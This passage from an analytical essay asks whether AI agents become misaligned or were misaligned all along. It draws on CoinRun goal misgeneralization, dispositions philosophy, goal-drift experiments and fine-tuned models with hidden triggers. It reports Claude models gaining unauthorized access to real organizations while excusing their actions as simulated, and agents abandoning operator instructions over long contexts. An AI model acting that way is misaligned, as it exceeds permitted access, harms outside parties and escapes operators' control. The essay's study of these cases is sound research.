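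The original model did not give the misaligned answers, and being easy to train into giving them is different from already being disposed to give them. A retrospective verdict therefore can't rest on the argument that the original model must have contained the misalignment because a few thousand pieces of code could hardly have taught it such opinions. The control experiments do suggest that the model brought something to the training. When the user in the examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, the same code did not produce similar misalignment. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intent in the examples matters, as well as the code.

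Fine-tuning produced an altered copy of GPT-4o, so "GPT-4o became misaligned" is true only of that copy. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for the effect, cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment shift substantially when researchers use different judges or thresholds to score the same outputs. This is a reason for caution about the exact figure of 20%, but less so about the difference from a model that gave no misaligned answers.

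Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the bad behavior in emergent misalignment is diffuse and doesn't serve any particular goal. They also report fine-tuned models that misbehave only when a trigger, such as a specific word, appears in the user's message. Someone who tested such a model in its original situation, without the trigger, would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't changed. A verdict on the model should therefore say both when it became misaligned and that it is misaligned only on messages that contain the trigger.

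### Fixed weights and a growing context

A language-model agent can also behave differently while its weights stay fixed. At each step, the model works from its context, which is text that includes its instructions, its earlier messages and whatever it has read since it started. The context grows as the agent works.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to their instructions over long runs. They put models in charge of a simulated investment fund, gave them goals such as minimizing carbon emissions, and then sent them news and emails that favored profit. All four models showed some goal drift, or departure from the goal in their instructions. The best one kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments). The researchers make claims only about the models' behavior, not their internal states.

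In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in random order, with a standing instruction that favored one value over another. In one experiment, the instruction favored speed over a repeated security check, while comments in the code argued for security. The violation rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini rose from zero to 100% by the ninth task, while two other models rarely violated the instruction. GPT-5 mini drifted toward security, a value that its training had probably strengthened, so its behavior was misaligned by the standard of the operator's instruction but may not have been by the standard of the developer's wishes. The arguments for security accumulated as the context grew, and Saebo and colleagues did not fully separate the effects of the two.

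Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, came closer to isolating the effect of context. They reused the investment simulation, where newer models showed essentially no drift in 30 steps on their own. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the assigned goal. So drift can pass from one model to another through the context, but the second model's weights affect whether it continues. GPT-5 mini had completely abandoned its instruction in the coding experiment, so its weights don't make it resist drift, or give in to it, in every situation.

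Whether the agent became misaligned depends on what "the agent" refers to. If it means the weights, the context is just another input, and GPT-5 mini is in the same position as the CoinRun agent. With the same weights, the model follows the instruction when the context is short and violates it when the context is long and full of contrary arguments. Restarting with a fresh context restores the old behavior.

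If the agent is the running instance, its accumulated context works as its memory, so something about the agent has changed. This reading doesn't apply to the CoinRun network, which had no memory. The philosopher David Chalmers defends a similar view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that users interact with virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation and distinct from both the abstract model and the hardware running it. On that view, "it became misaligned at the ninth task" can be literally true.

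*Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the more radical possibility that, if a model has distinct, stable personas, switching between them during a conversation might replace one individual with another. In that case, no single individual went from aligned to misaligned. The evidence for such personas is still unsettled, but operators don't have to wait for it to make their decisions. They need to judge the instance when deciding whether to stop a run, and the weights when deciding whether to use the model at all.

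### Models told that they were in a simulation

These distinctions matter for four real incidents that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described in September 2026 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. In each test, the model had to find hidden information on a fictional target. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

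The weights were fixed during each run. The shift began in the world, where actions that would have been harmless in a simulation affected real organizations. The inputs soon changed too, as the models came across evidence that the systems were real. An observer then had to work out whether the models were acting reasonably on false information or ignoring signs that it was false.

In its initial report on July 30, Anthropic described three incidents found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It considered them closer to operational failures because the models kept referring to the internet as simulated. In September it revised this judgment and said that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now identified two forms of misalignment, which were biased reasoning, in which models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a tendency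 to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate instances of the model the evidence from its run piece by piece, and those instances judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only 1% of its actions. When the researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 was more likely to say that they might be real but not significantly less likely to continue. An explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from pursuing its original plan, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

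Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. In replays, it acted against the target about 69% of the time. More evidence that the company was real did not change this rate, but a notice that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and a prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

Context also mattered. A reminder of the task's limits made Mythos 5 stop immediately 90% of the time if it was the latest message, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since. So the running instance may also have changed, as in the goal-drift experiments, though that doesn't mean the weights became misaligned during the run.

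Earlier tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. When it later built simulated exercises of this kind, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates may not carry over to real systems, because the exercises were designed to provoke bad behavior and in every harmful run the model correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. But the high rate for Mythos 5 suggests that the released weights already had the tendency and that a suitable test could have found it.

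Mythos 5 also misbehaved when it was connected to the internet on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the model took unauthorized actions on the internet after the testers had given it access.

The earlier good results may have been accurate for the situations they covered, which fits a distribution-indexed verdict. But a retrospective verdict has more support here than in CoinRun, because some bad behavior had already appeared during training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions by saying that its surroundings were simulated. This was true, much as it was true in CoinRun's training levels that the coin was at the end. But Anthropic considers the excuse worrying even when the premise is true.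 It suspects that training in so many simulations may have biased its models toward assuming that they are in one, though it found no definitive root cause.

The available evidence also doesn't show that the weights got worse late in training. On a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, the average score for biased reasoning improved from about 5.2 midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning to 4.1 in the final model. A version that received more training on appropriate boundaries from the same midpoint scored 2.8, so Mythos 5 could have improved more.

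### Matching the verdict to the change

The available verdicts depend on what changed and on whether "the agent" means the weights or a running instance.

| What changed | Example | Is "it became misaligned" literally true? | Available verdicts on the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation, with weights and memory fixed | CoinRun agent | No, it is shorthand | Retrospective, distribution-indexed or indeterminacy |
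| The weights and the surroundings, through the agent's own learning | Tree-chopping agent | Yes, for its behavior | Time-indexed for behavior; possibly indeterminacy for its early goal |
| The weights, through further training | Fine-tuned GPT-4o | Yes, for the altered copy | Time-indexed, with a range added if there is a trigger |
| The context, with weights fixed | GPT-5 mini as a coding agent | For the running instance, but not for the weights | Time-indexed for the instance; distribution-indexed or retrospective for the weights |
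| The world, followed by the inputs | Claude models in the 2026 incidents | Not for the weights; possibly for a running instance | Distribution-indexed or retrospective for the weights |

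## The case that the agent was misaligned all along

When an agent's weights stay fixed and only its situation changes, many people find it natural to say that it was misaligned all along. If the agent runs past coins today and nothing about it has changed since yesterday, then something seems to have been wrong with it yesterday too. This thought can support several arguments, which don't all establish the same thing.

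### The unchanged weights

The most direct argument concerns the CoinRun agent as it was at the end of training:

1. The agent had the same weights at the end of training as in the test.
2. The weights determine how likely the agent is to take each action in response to any picture.
3. So at the end of training, the agent would already have tended to run past a coin that was somewhere other than the right-hand end.
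4. An agent with that tendency is misaligned.
5. So the agent was misaligned at the end of training.

The claims about what the agent would have done are hard to dispute, since nothing in the agent changed before the test.

Shah and colleagues trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and another with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20%. The second agent went on to collect coins wherever they were. If someone had run both agents only on levels with the coin at the end, their records would have looked much the same, but the second would already have been the better choice for anyone who planned to move the coin. A verdict based only on those records would miss this difference, while the distribution-indexed verdict already counts the first agent as misaligned on levels with a moved coin.

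The argument also doesn't show that the agent was misaligned throughout training, because the unchanged weights are evidence only about the finished agent. During training, the algorithm kept changing the weights, and the untrained network had no tendency to run skillfully anywhere. To find out when the tendency to ignore coins appeared, someone would have to test copies of the network saved at different points in training.

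No measurement of the weights could confirm the claim that an agent with this tendency is misaligned, because that claim, unlike the others, is about which facts the word "misaligned" describes.

### The fragile glass

People often ascribe dispositions to things that have never shown them, such as fragility to a glass that has never been struck. For a long time, many philosophers explained this with a simple rule: something is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if it received the stimulus. By this rule, the CoinRun agent was disposed to run past displaced coins the whole time it was playing ordinary levels.

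In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis rejects the rule but defends a principle that supports the retrospective verdict better. He holds that two things with the same intrinsic properties, subject to the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. He imagines a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass and will instantly cast a spell to make it sturdy if anything strikes it. The glass would therefore not break if struck. Lewis calls a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish when put to the test, and he argues that the glass is still fragile, because it is an exact duplicate of fragile glasses from the same production line and the sorcerer has done nothing to it yet.

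Applied to CoinRun, the principle implies that the agent had the same dispositions on the last training level as on the first test level, because it was intrinsically the same. It therefore already had the habit of ignoring displaced coins during training, even though the algorithm would probably have corrected that habit if such coins had started to appear. The likely correction doesn't show that the agent lacked the habit, because the algorithm was in the sorcerer's position, and the fact that it would have changed the agent doesn't alter what the agent was like beforehand. The algorithm was also slower than the sorcerer, since the agent would have had to miss some coins before the algorithm could correct it.

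Coin placement was more like packing material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a fragile glass packed so carefully that it would survive a blow. Unlike the sorcerer, the packing doesn't change the glass and only blocks the process by which a blow would break it. Philosophers call this a mask. In training, the agent could ignore the coins and still reach every one, because the coin was always where the agent was already going.

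The encyclopedia also covers the opposite case, with an example from Lewis. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam tears the dish apart whenever he hears it. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile, because the man would be the one breaking it. The CoinRun agent's training record can be read the same way. The agent reached coin after coin, but the level generator put each coin in its path. On this reading, the agent only appeared to have a disposition to seek coins.

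According to the encyclopedia, the philosophers Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They hold that it is only disposed to break when struck *without the packing*. Similarly, the agent could be described as disposed to miss coins that weren't at the right-hand end, but not as disposed to miss coins, which is very close to the distribution-indexed verdict. Lewis seems to prefer the more specific description for the packed glass, although, according to the encyclopedia, this fits badly with his principle that duplicates have the same dispositions. Philosophers also disagree about whether all dispositions are independent of a thing's surroundings.

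This dispute is less damaging in the CoinRun agent's case than it looks. Both sides agree about what the glass would do with and without the packing. They could also agree that the agent, while still on its training levels, was disposed to run past coins placed elsewhere. They would disagree about whether it was disposed to run past coins, without the qualification "placed elsewhere".

### One goal before and after

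Another argument is an inference to the best explanation of the agent's behavior. The goal of going right explains what the agent did both in training and in the test. To claim that it wanted the coin in training, one would apparently have to add that it acquired a new goal when the coin moved, but nothing happened inside it that could have caused this. So in both periods the agent's goal was to go right, which was the wrong goal because its designers wanted it to get the coin.

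The test behavior fits this explanation well. Langosco and colleagues replaced the wall at the end of the level with one the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) shows an agent of the same kind jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely while a coin is visible behind it. That agent collected the coin on 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small advantage may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. But Langosco and colleagues' agent missed fewer coins than a policy that couldn't see them would have, so it may have been weakly attracted to coins.

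Another explanation doesn't require a change of goal, however. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent trained to pursue a coin in a fixed place might not recognize it anywhere else. The coin would have been the agent's goal all along, and the agent would go to the wrong place by mistake, like Christiano's assistant with the apples, which counts as aligned despite its mistake.

The best evidence against this explanation comes from the agent's internal state. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) studied whether a CoinRun agent could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help improved its performance, but methods that relied on the agent's internal state didn't call for help until the agent had already made mistakes. Trinh and Nguyen investigated why, and their results suggested that the internal state did not represent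 the coin at all. If so, the agent could hardly have been trying to reach the coin, or have been mistaken about where it was.

This supports the claim that the agent never had the coin as its goal more strongly than the claim that its goal was to go right. But the first claim may not be enough to show that the agent was misaligned all along. A ball rolling down a hill doesn't have the coin as its goal either, and we wouldn't call it misaligned. The argument works only if the agent had some other goal, and it assumes that there was a single goal to find.

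Even if the agent had a goal before the shift, we still have to ask whether a goal can be misaligned while it produces the intended behavior. A taxi driver who cares only about the fare will take passengers where they want to go as long as the fare depends on it. People who agree about everything the driver wants could still disagree about whether the driver's aims are aligned with the passengers'. Some would say they are aligned under those conditions, and others would say they aren't and that the payment system hides this.

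### A hidden trigger

Some models seem misaligned before they have done anything wrong in use. Betley and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned models that misbehave only when a trigger appears in the user's message. Suppose a company installs such a model and no customer uses the trigger in the first month. Few people would say the model was aligned that month and would become misaligned only when somebody typed the trigger.

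An argument by analogy extends this judgment to CoinRun. In both cases, fixed weights produce good behavior on one set of inputs and bad behavior on another, so the bad behavior stays hidden until an input from the second set arrives. If the model with the trigger was misaligned during the month when it behaved well, the CoinRun agent was misaligned during training.

The analogy shows that good behavior in use, however long it lasts, is compatible with misalignment. It also counts against the time-indexed verdict, because a customer's choice of words seems unlikely to be what makes a model misaligned. But the two cases differ in their training. The researchers put the trigger and the bad behavior that went with it in the model's training data, so anyone who assessed the model on its full training distribution would find it misaligned. The CoinRun agent never encountered a moved coin in training,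 so the same kind of assessment would find nothing wrong with it.

People may also react strongly to the trigger because they expect someone to use it. If the trigger were a million random characters that its creator had deleted and nobody could reproduce, they would have no reason to expect this. The weights would still contain the same kind of disposition, but the case for calling the model misaligned would be weaker, and the case for refusing to use it would almost disappear. If so, the original judgment depended partly on which inputs were likely to arrive, not just on how the model would respond to them.

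### What an unlimited experimenter could learn

In the discussion of Demski's *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, tries to identify an agent's true goal without relying on any particular set of inputs. He equates the agent's internal objective with what it would pursue across every possible environment. If an agent does badly at some goal X after a shift, then by this test it may never have cared about X, and only seemed to because the experiments so far were too limited.

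Harris relied on a theorem about inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of an agent's rewards from its behavior. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that attaches a fixed reward to each of *d* possible states. The experimenter doesn't know the rewards but can decide where each action leads from each state. The agent then behaves optimally in whatever environment it gets.

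Observing an agent in one environment is usually not enough to determine what it values. In an example from the paper, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square called x. It may value only x, or it may also put a smaller value on another square, y, and pass through y when this doesn't lengthen the trip. By rearranging the walls, the experimenter can discover that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four steps away.

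An experimenter with complete control can recover all the rewards in two stages. The first stage finds the states that the agent values most and least. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent stay in one state or move to the other. Its choice shows which state it values at least as much as the other. One experiment can test many pairs at once and eliminate half the candidates, so about log₂ *d* experiments can find the best of *d* states. The same method finds the worst.

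In the second stage, the agent chooses between staying in some other state *s* and taking a gamble. The gamble leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state with probability 1 − α, and the agent then stays there. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent is indifferent, at which point

R(s) = α R_min + (1 − α) R_max

where R(s) is the reward for *s*, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards. If the worst state counts as 0 and the best as 1, the reward for *s* is simply 1 − α. The number of experiments needed to estimate every reward to within ε grows only as log(d/ε).

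Two kinds of uncertainty remain. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the agent's choices, so no experiment can detect it. Amin and Singh regard this as a mere choice of units. The more serious uncertainty is that the agent may value every state equally. Any behavior is optimal for such an agent, so it may appear to pursue a goal it doesn't have.

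If the theorem applied to the CoinRun agent, an experimenter could offer it a choice between the coin and the right-hand end. But the theorem couldn't show that the agent had the same goal in training as in the test, because Amin and Singh assume that one set of rewards explains the agent's behavior in every environment. Harris's conclusion that an agent may never have cared about X depends on that assumption.

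The theorem's other conditions are also demanding. It assumes fixed, finite sets of states and actions and an agent that acts optimally. It also requires an experimenter with complete control, which Amin and Singh themselves think is unrealistic. They simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged at least one reward by more than 5, when the highest reward was 10. They therefore developed a way to choose a series of informative mazes.

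The CoinRun agent fails the condition of optimal behavior for a deeper reason than occasional clumsiness. The agent in the theorem adapts to each new environment as if it knew where every action now leads, but the CoinRun network has one fixed rule from pictures to actions. For any proposed goal that makes some states better than others, an experimenter can start the network in a state that isn't the best. The experimenter can then arrange the environment so that the action the network takes there keeps it in place, while a different action leads to the best state. The network will stay there forever, but an agent with that goal would leave. Since this works for every such goal, including going right, the only rewards consistent with the network's behavior in all environments are those that are equal in every state. Taken literally, Harris's test therefore implies that the CoinRun agent never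 had any goal.

Harris later recognized this possibility in an update to his comment. He noted that running every possible experiment on an agent might rule out every reward function except one that is the same for all states. This could mean that the agent never pursues anything coherent, or that it coherently pursues different goals on different distributions. He concluded that it is "strictly incorrect" to speak of *the* internal objective of an agent without specifying the distributions to which it applies. Harris had given the clearest statement of the retrospective verdict, but his updated position is much closer to the distribution-indexed one.

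His second possibility also limits what we can infer from unchanged weights. An agent with the same weights before and after a shift need not pursue the same goal in both. A language model with fixed weights can try to win or lose a game of chess, depending on its instructions. Its disposition to follow those instructions stays constant even as its goal changes from one game to another. The CoinRun agent is much simpler and gives little sign of switching goals in this way, but that had to be found by studying the agent, because its fixed weights alone would not have established it.

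### Every agent fails somewhere

The main objection to the retrospective verdict is that it seems to make every agent misaligned, as does a behavioral definition that counts every conceivable situation. Shah and colleagues' agent that learned to collect coins anywhere would surely fail on some level nobody has thought of, and any human employee would likewise fail in some situation.

Counting only the situations in which the agent competently pursues the wrong thing probably doesn't exclude enough of them. It does exclude an agent that fails because someone has swapped the effects of its buttons, since that agent has lost its skill and needn't count as misaligned. But any training leaves some features together that could later be separated, such as the color and shape of the yellow line in Langosco and colleagues' maze. When they are separated, a capable agent will follow one of them, and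 its designers may have wanted it to follow the other. Langosco and colleagues expect complex environments to be full of proxies for the intended goal. An agent that has passed every test so far may therefore still have a preference that those tests didn't reveal.

A more promising answer is to restrict the situations themselves. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith uses the term dangerous inputs for situations in which an AI system could successfully go rogue. Developers can't safely test a system on such inputs, because a failure might be catastrophic and leave them no second attempt. They have to rely on good behavior carrying over from inputs that are safe to test. Carlsmith points out that the system needs to behave well only on "the dangerous inputs to which it will, in fact, be exposed", not on every conceivable one.

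Carlsmith is describing what safety requires, not defining alignment, but a defender of the retrospective verdict can borrow the idea. An agent would then count as misaligned if it is disposed to fail in situations it will actually face. A trigger that no one can reproduce would no longer make a model misaligned. The CoinRun agent would still count as misaligned, because researchers later tested it with displaced coins. The verdict would therefore distinguish between agents, which it must do to be useful.

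However, this answer still judges the agent over a distribution, now the situations in its future instead of those in its training, and the verdict changes if that range does. As with Hubinger's standard of every input a model ever receives, the verdict on the training period would also depend on whether the researchers went on to run the test. Another participant in the discussion of Demski's post suggested using the inputs that are reasonably likely to occur in practice, which partly avoids this problem. We can judge how likely it was, as of the last day of training, that somebody would move the coin, whatever happened afterward.

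That participant added that an internal objective, in the usual sense of the term, has to apply to every input. This may be why the judgment that the agent was misaligned all along seems natural when people talk about its goal but excessive when they talk about whether its behavior is acceptable. We expect a goal to stay the same across situations, but we expect acceptable behavior only in the situations that matter.

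The range can also change because the agent changes. Carlsmith notes that more situations become dangerous as a system becomes more capable. An ordinary conversation might be harmless with today's system but dangerous with one that is extremely good at manipulating people. So two agents with equally bad aims could differ in whether they are disposed to do harm in the situations they will face.

The way we judge people doesn't settle which range to use, or even whether to judge by dispositions at all. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him if he had the chance, though Bob has never had it. This is a judgment about Bob's disposition, and it would be false if he were secretly murderous, however well he had behaved. But the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *Moral Luck* (1979), describes a man who leaves Germany on business in 1930 and leads a quiet, harmless life in Argentina.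 Had he stayed, he might have become an officer in a concentration camp. Nagel observes that we judge people for what they actually do, and not just for what they would have done in other circumstances, even though their circumstances are largely a matter of luck. He finds this practice troubling but doesn't think we can easily give it up.

Even if we knew what the man in Argentina would have done in Germany, we couldn't convict him of it. We would have good reason never to put him in charge of prisoners, but perhaps no reason to stop buying from his business. If "misaligned" works like "guilty", it doesn't apply to the CoinRun agent before it first ran past a coin. It may well apply if it works like "untrustworthy", but then we have to say what we would have been trusting the agent to do. The unchanged weights show that the finished agent was disposed to run past displaced coins before anyone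 moved one, but they don't settle which of these words "misaligned" resembles.

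## The case that the agent was aligned in training and misaligned later

If "misaligned" describes an agent only in situations where it fails to do what people want, then the CoinRun agent may have been aligned in training and misaligned in the test. Similarly, when somebody changes a front door's lock, the old key stops working, but nobody concludes that it was always the wrong key.

This kind of verdict says that an agent is aligned only on certain levels or at a certain time. If the agent's weights are fixed, the time mostly indicates where the coin was, so the claim that needs defending is that an agent can be aligned on some levels and not others.

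### The key and the lock

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker pointed out that his key could lose its disposition to open his front door without changing at all, if someone fitted a different kind of lock. The key would be an exact duplicate of what it was before, but it would no longer open the door. The example therefore threatens the principle that supported the retrospective verdict, Lewis's claim that exact duplicates have the same dispositions.

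Defenders of Lewis's principle answer that the key has only ever had one relevant disposition, to open locks of a certain type, and still has it. Similarly, the CoinRun agent may only ever have been disposed to reach the right-hand end, and "disposed to reach the coin" may just be another way to describe that disposition on levels where the coin was at that end.

The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick thinks this answer fails. She argues that some dispositions, such as weight, vulnerability, visibility and recognizability, are extrinsic: they depend partly on a thing's surroundings. A suitcase weighs less on the Moon, and a town becomes more vulnerable when its garrison leaves, even if its walls are unchanged. According to the encyclopedia, such examples are hard to dismiss. The philosopher Seungbae Park argues against both McKitrick's definition and her examples.

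Whoever is right about dispositions, words like "vulnerable" are useful because they describe a thing's surroundings as well as the thing itself. A general who asks whether a town is vulnerable wants to know about both its walls and its garrison. "Aligned" may work the same way if people ask whether an agent is aligned because they want to know what will happen when they use it.

On this view, moving the coin did make the agent misaligned, but the change was what the philosopher Peter Geach called a "Cambridge" change. In a passage from *Logic Matters* (1972) that Paul (2014) reproduces in *'Cambridge' changes*, Geach criticizes Bertrand Russell and J. M. E. McTaggart, two Cambridge philosophers who had explained change as a thing having contradictory attributes at different times. By that test, Socrates changes when young Theaetetus outgrows him, and butter changes when its price rises.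 Geach held that every real change involves a Cambridge change, but that some Cambridge changes involve no real change. He admitted that the sense in which the butter stays the same is hard to spell out.

The CoinRun agent became misaligned in roughly the way that butter becomes expensive. Butter's price can rise without any change in the butter, and the rise doesn't mean that the butter was expensive all along. Similarly, a defender of the retrospective verdict can correctly argue that nothing happened to the agent, but it doesn't follow that the agent was misaligned all along. Its change from aligned to misaligned was real and worth noticing, even though the cause was outside the agent.

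Weberman, in *Cambridge changes revisited*, goes further and argues that some purely relational changes are genuine changes. His argument depends on our identifying some things, such as social phenomena, by properties that don't reduce to physical ones. The CoinRun network is hard to count among these, since its weights are enough to identify it. A scheduling service that a firm relies on might be a better candidate, because its role in the firm is part of what makes it that service.

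But the comparison with the key has a weakness, because whether a key is right also depends on what the customer ordered. The locksmith's customer wanted a key for one particular lock. If he had instead ordered a master key for the whole building, and the locksmith had cut a key that fitted only the front door and tried it only there, the customer could fairly complain that it had been the wrong key from the start.

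### What the designers had asked for

In CoinRun, the designers clearly wanted the agent to go to the coin. The goal was equally clear in another game by Langosco and colleagues, where the agent used keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest but nothing for the keys. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless and fetching them delayed the reward. Collecting keys had served the designers well while keys were scarce, but they had only ever wanted keys as a means of opening chests.

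The experiment with the line and the gem is harder to judge. The yellow line was in a random place in each training maze, so the agent could not rely on location, as the CoinRun agent did. It had to recognize the line by sight, and could do so by either color or shape. When it later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102).

The agent's choice of the yellow gem over the red line was a failure only if the designers cared about shape. Nothing in the training settles whether they did, because the reward was for yellow lines, which have both that color and that shape. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization also requires a low reward in the test, and nobody can say whether the reward was low without deciding what a red line and a yellow gem are worth.

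Suppose the designers had never thought about red lines. Then the agent did everything they wanted at the time of training. If they later decide that they care about shape, the agent is misaligned on the new mazes, and if they decide that they care about color, it is aligned. Neither decision changes the agent or the maze. Someone who says the agent was misaligned all along would have to hold that it had the wrong goal in training, when there was no right goal to compare it with.

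One can object that people's intentions reach beyond the cases they have considered. In the example of the assistant that kept proposing restaurants during the pandemic, Alice had probably never considered in 2019 whether she would want to meet friends indoors during a deadly epidemic. If asked, she would presumably have said no, so in that sense her wishes already covered the case. The designers of the maze might have answered just as quickly that they wanted the line, or they might have had no preference. The indexed verdict is supported only if they had no preference. The argument for that verdict therefore doesn't extend to CoinRun, where the designers would have said that they wanted the coin.

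### How many cases make a disposition

Even when it is clear what the designers want, someone has to decide how often the agent must do it, and in which situations. In *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, Manley and Wasserman (2008) propose a theory of dispositions that allows for both decisions. In their theory, a thing is disposed to react in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would react that way in a suitable proportion of the cases where the stimulus occurs. A case is a specific scenario, such as a drop from one meter onto a floor of a certain hardness.

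One of their examples, which Vetter discusses in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, shows why they want a proportion. A concrete block withstands enormous forces but breaks if it lands on one particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force. Nobody would call the block fragile because of that one case, or deny that a crystal glass is fragile just because it would survive being dropped in one odd way.

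This partly answers the worry that the retrospective verdict makes every agent misaligned, since an agent that fails only on one freak level is like the block. But it also weakens the retrospective verdict. The agent's weights determine how it responds to any particular level, but on Manley and Wasserman's account, whether it is disposed to get coins, without further qualification, depends on how we count the levels. If we count levels in proportion to how often they came up in training, the agent has this disposition. If we count every possible coin position equally, the agent misses a large share of the coins, and we might hesitate to say it has the disposition.

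The proportion that counts as suitable also varies. Manley and Wasserman imagine a man who is disposed to become violent in the evening, although he would do so on only about a third of evenings. Vetter suggests that a typical fragile thing would break in at least 70% of cases where someone drops it. She thinks the figure may well be below 1% if we also count the hours a glass spends safely in a cupboard, even though the glass is just as fragile.

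Vetter objects that if a suitable proportion can be almost anything, the term is not very informative. She asks what the proportion should be suitable for, and finds no answer in Manley and Wasserman. People who use AI agents can give one, because they have a use in mind and can say how much failure is acceptable for it. This makes the standard less mysterious but also makes it depend on the user. The standard can be very strict where failure is harmful. For example, being peaceful on two evenings out of three is not enough for anyone to recommend Fred as a dinner guest.

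Proportions also raise a technical difficulty. The encyclopedia points out that the sets of cases are infinite and mostly the same size, so it is hard to say that one makes up a larger share than another. A case's weight is also supposed to depend on factors such as its closeness to the actual world. CoinRun avoids most of this because a program generates the levels and makes some more likely than others. The proportion of levels on which the agent gets the coin is therefore the probability that it gets the coin on the next level. Outside a game there is usually no such program, so somebody has to estimate what the agent will meet.

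### A failure rate under stated conditions

Engineers commonly index reliability to a time and a set of conditions, defining it as the probability that an item will do its job for that time under those conditions. A pump might have a low failure rate in fresh water and a high one in seawater. If a customer installs it on a boat, its maker can quote both figures without having to say that the pump was unreliable all along, or that it became unreliable on the day it left port.

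An invented example shows how much can depend on the conditions. Suppose an agent with fixed weights gets the coin on 99% of levels like those in training, and on 40% of levels where someone has moved the coin. If a share *q* of its levels are of the second kind, its overall success rate is

0.99(1 − q) + 0.40q = 0.99 − 0.59q

Suppose also that we call the agent aligned if this rate is at least 95%. It then counts as aligned as long as 0.59*q* is at most 0.04, or *q* is at most about 6.8%. The agent would therefore be aligned if coins were moved on 6% of levels but misaligned if they were moved on 10%.

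Now add a second invented agent, which gets the coin on 96% of levels of either kind.

| Share of levels with a moved coin | First agent's success rate | Second agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| 2% | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| 6% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| 10% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 69.5% | 96.0% |

The first agent is better until the share reaches about 5.1%, and the second is better after that. So we can't even say which agent is more aligned without specifying the mix of levels, unless we have some other reason to prefer steady performance.

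In this example, the 99% and the 40% are both facts about the first agent, and both were true on the last day of training. The share *q* is a fact about the world. Someone who says the agent was flawed all along is thinking of the 40%, while someone who calls it aligned in training is thinking of a time when *q* was zero. They may agree about every number and disagree only about which ones the word "aligned" should depend on.

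Dividing the levels into two kinds is a simplification. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with cheese in the top right corner, and then with the cheese at random places in a region around that corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner during training. An agent can therefore rely on a proxy that is already imperfect in training, and "aligned on the training levels" may describe only its average behavior across those levels.

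The pump's maker also has an advantage over the agent's developer, because people know that salt corrodes metal and so know to ask about seawater. A developer who hadn't set up the CoinRun experiment on purpose would have had little reason to list "coin at the right-hand end" as an operating condition unless he already suspected that the agent was ignoring coins.

### Choosing a convenient range

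Judging alignment relative to a set of situations makes it easy to cheat. Almost any agent does well in some situations, and its developer can declare it aligned on those. For example, a developer could call an agent that fails every Tuesday aligned on the other six days.

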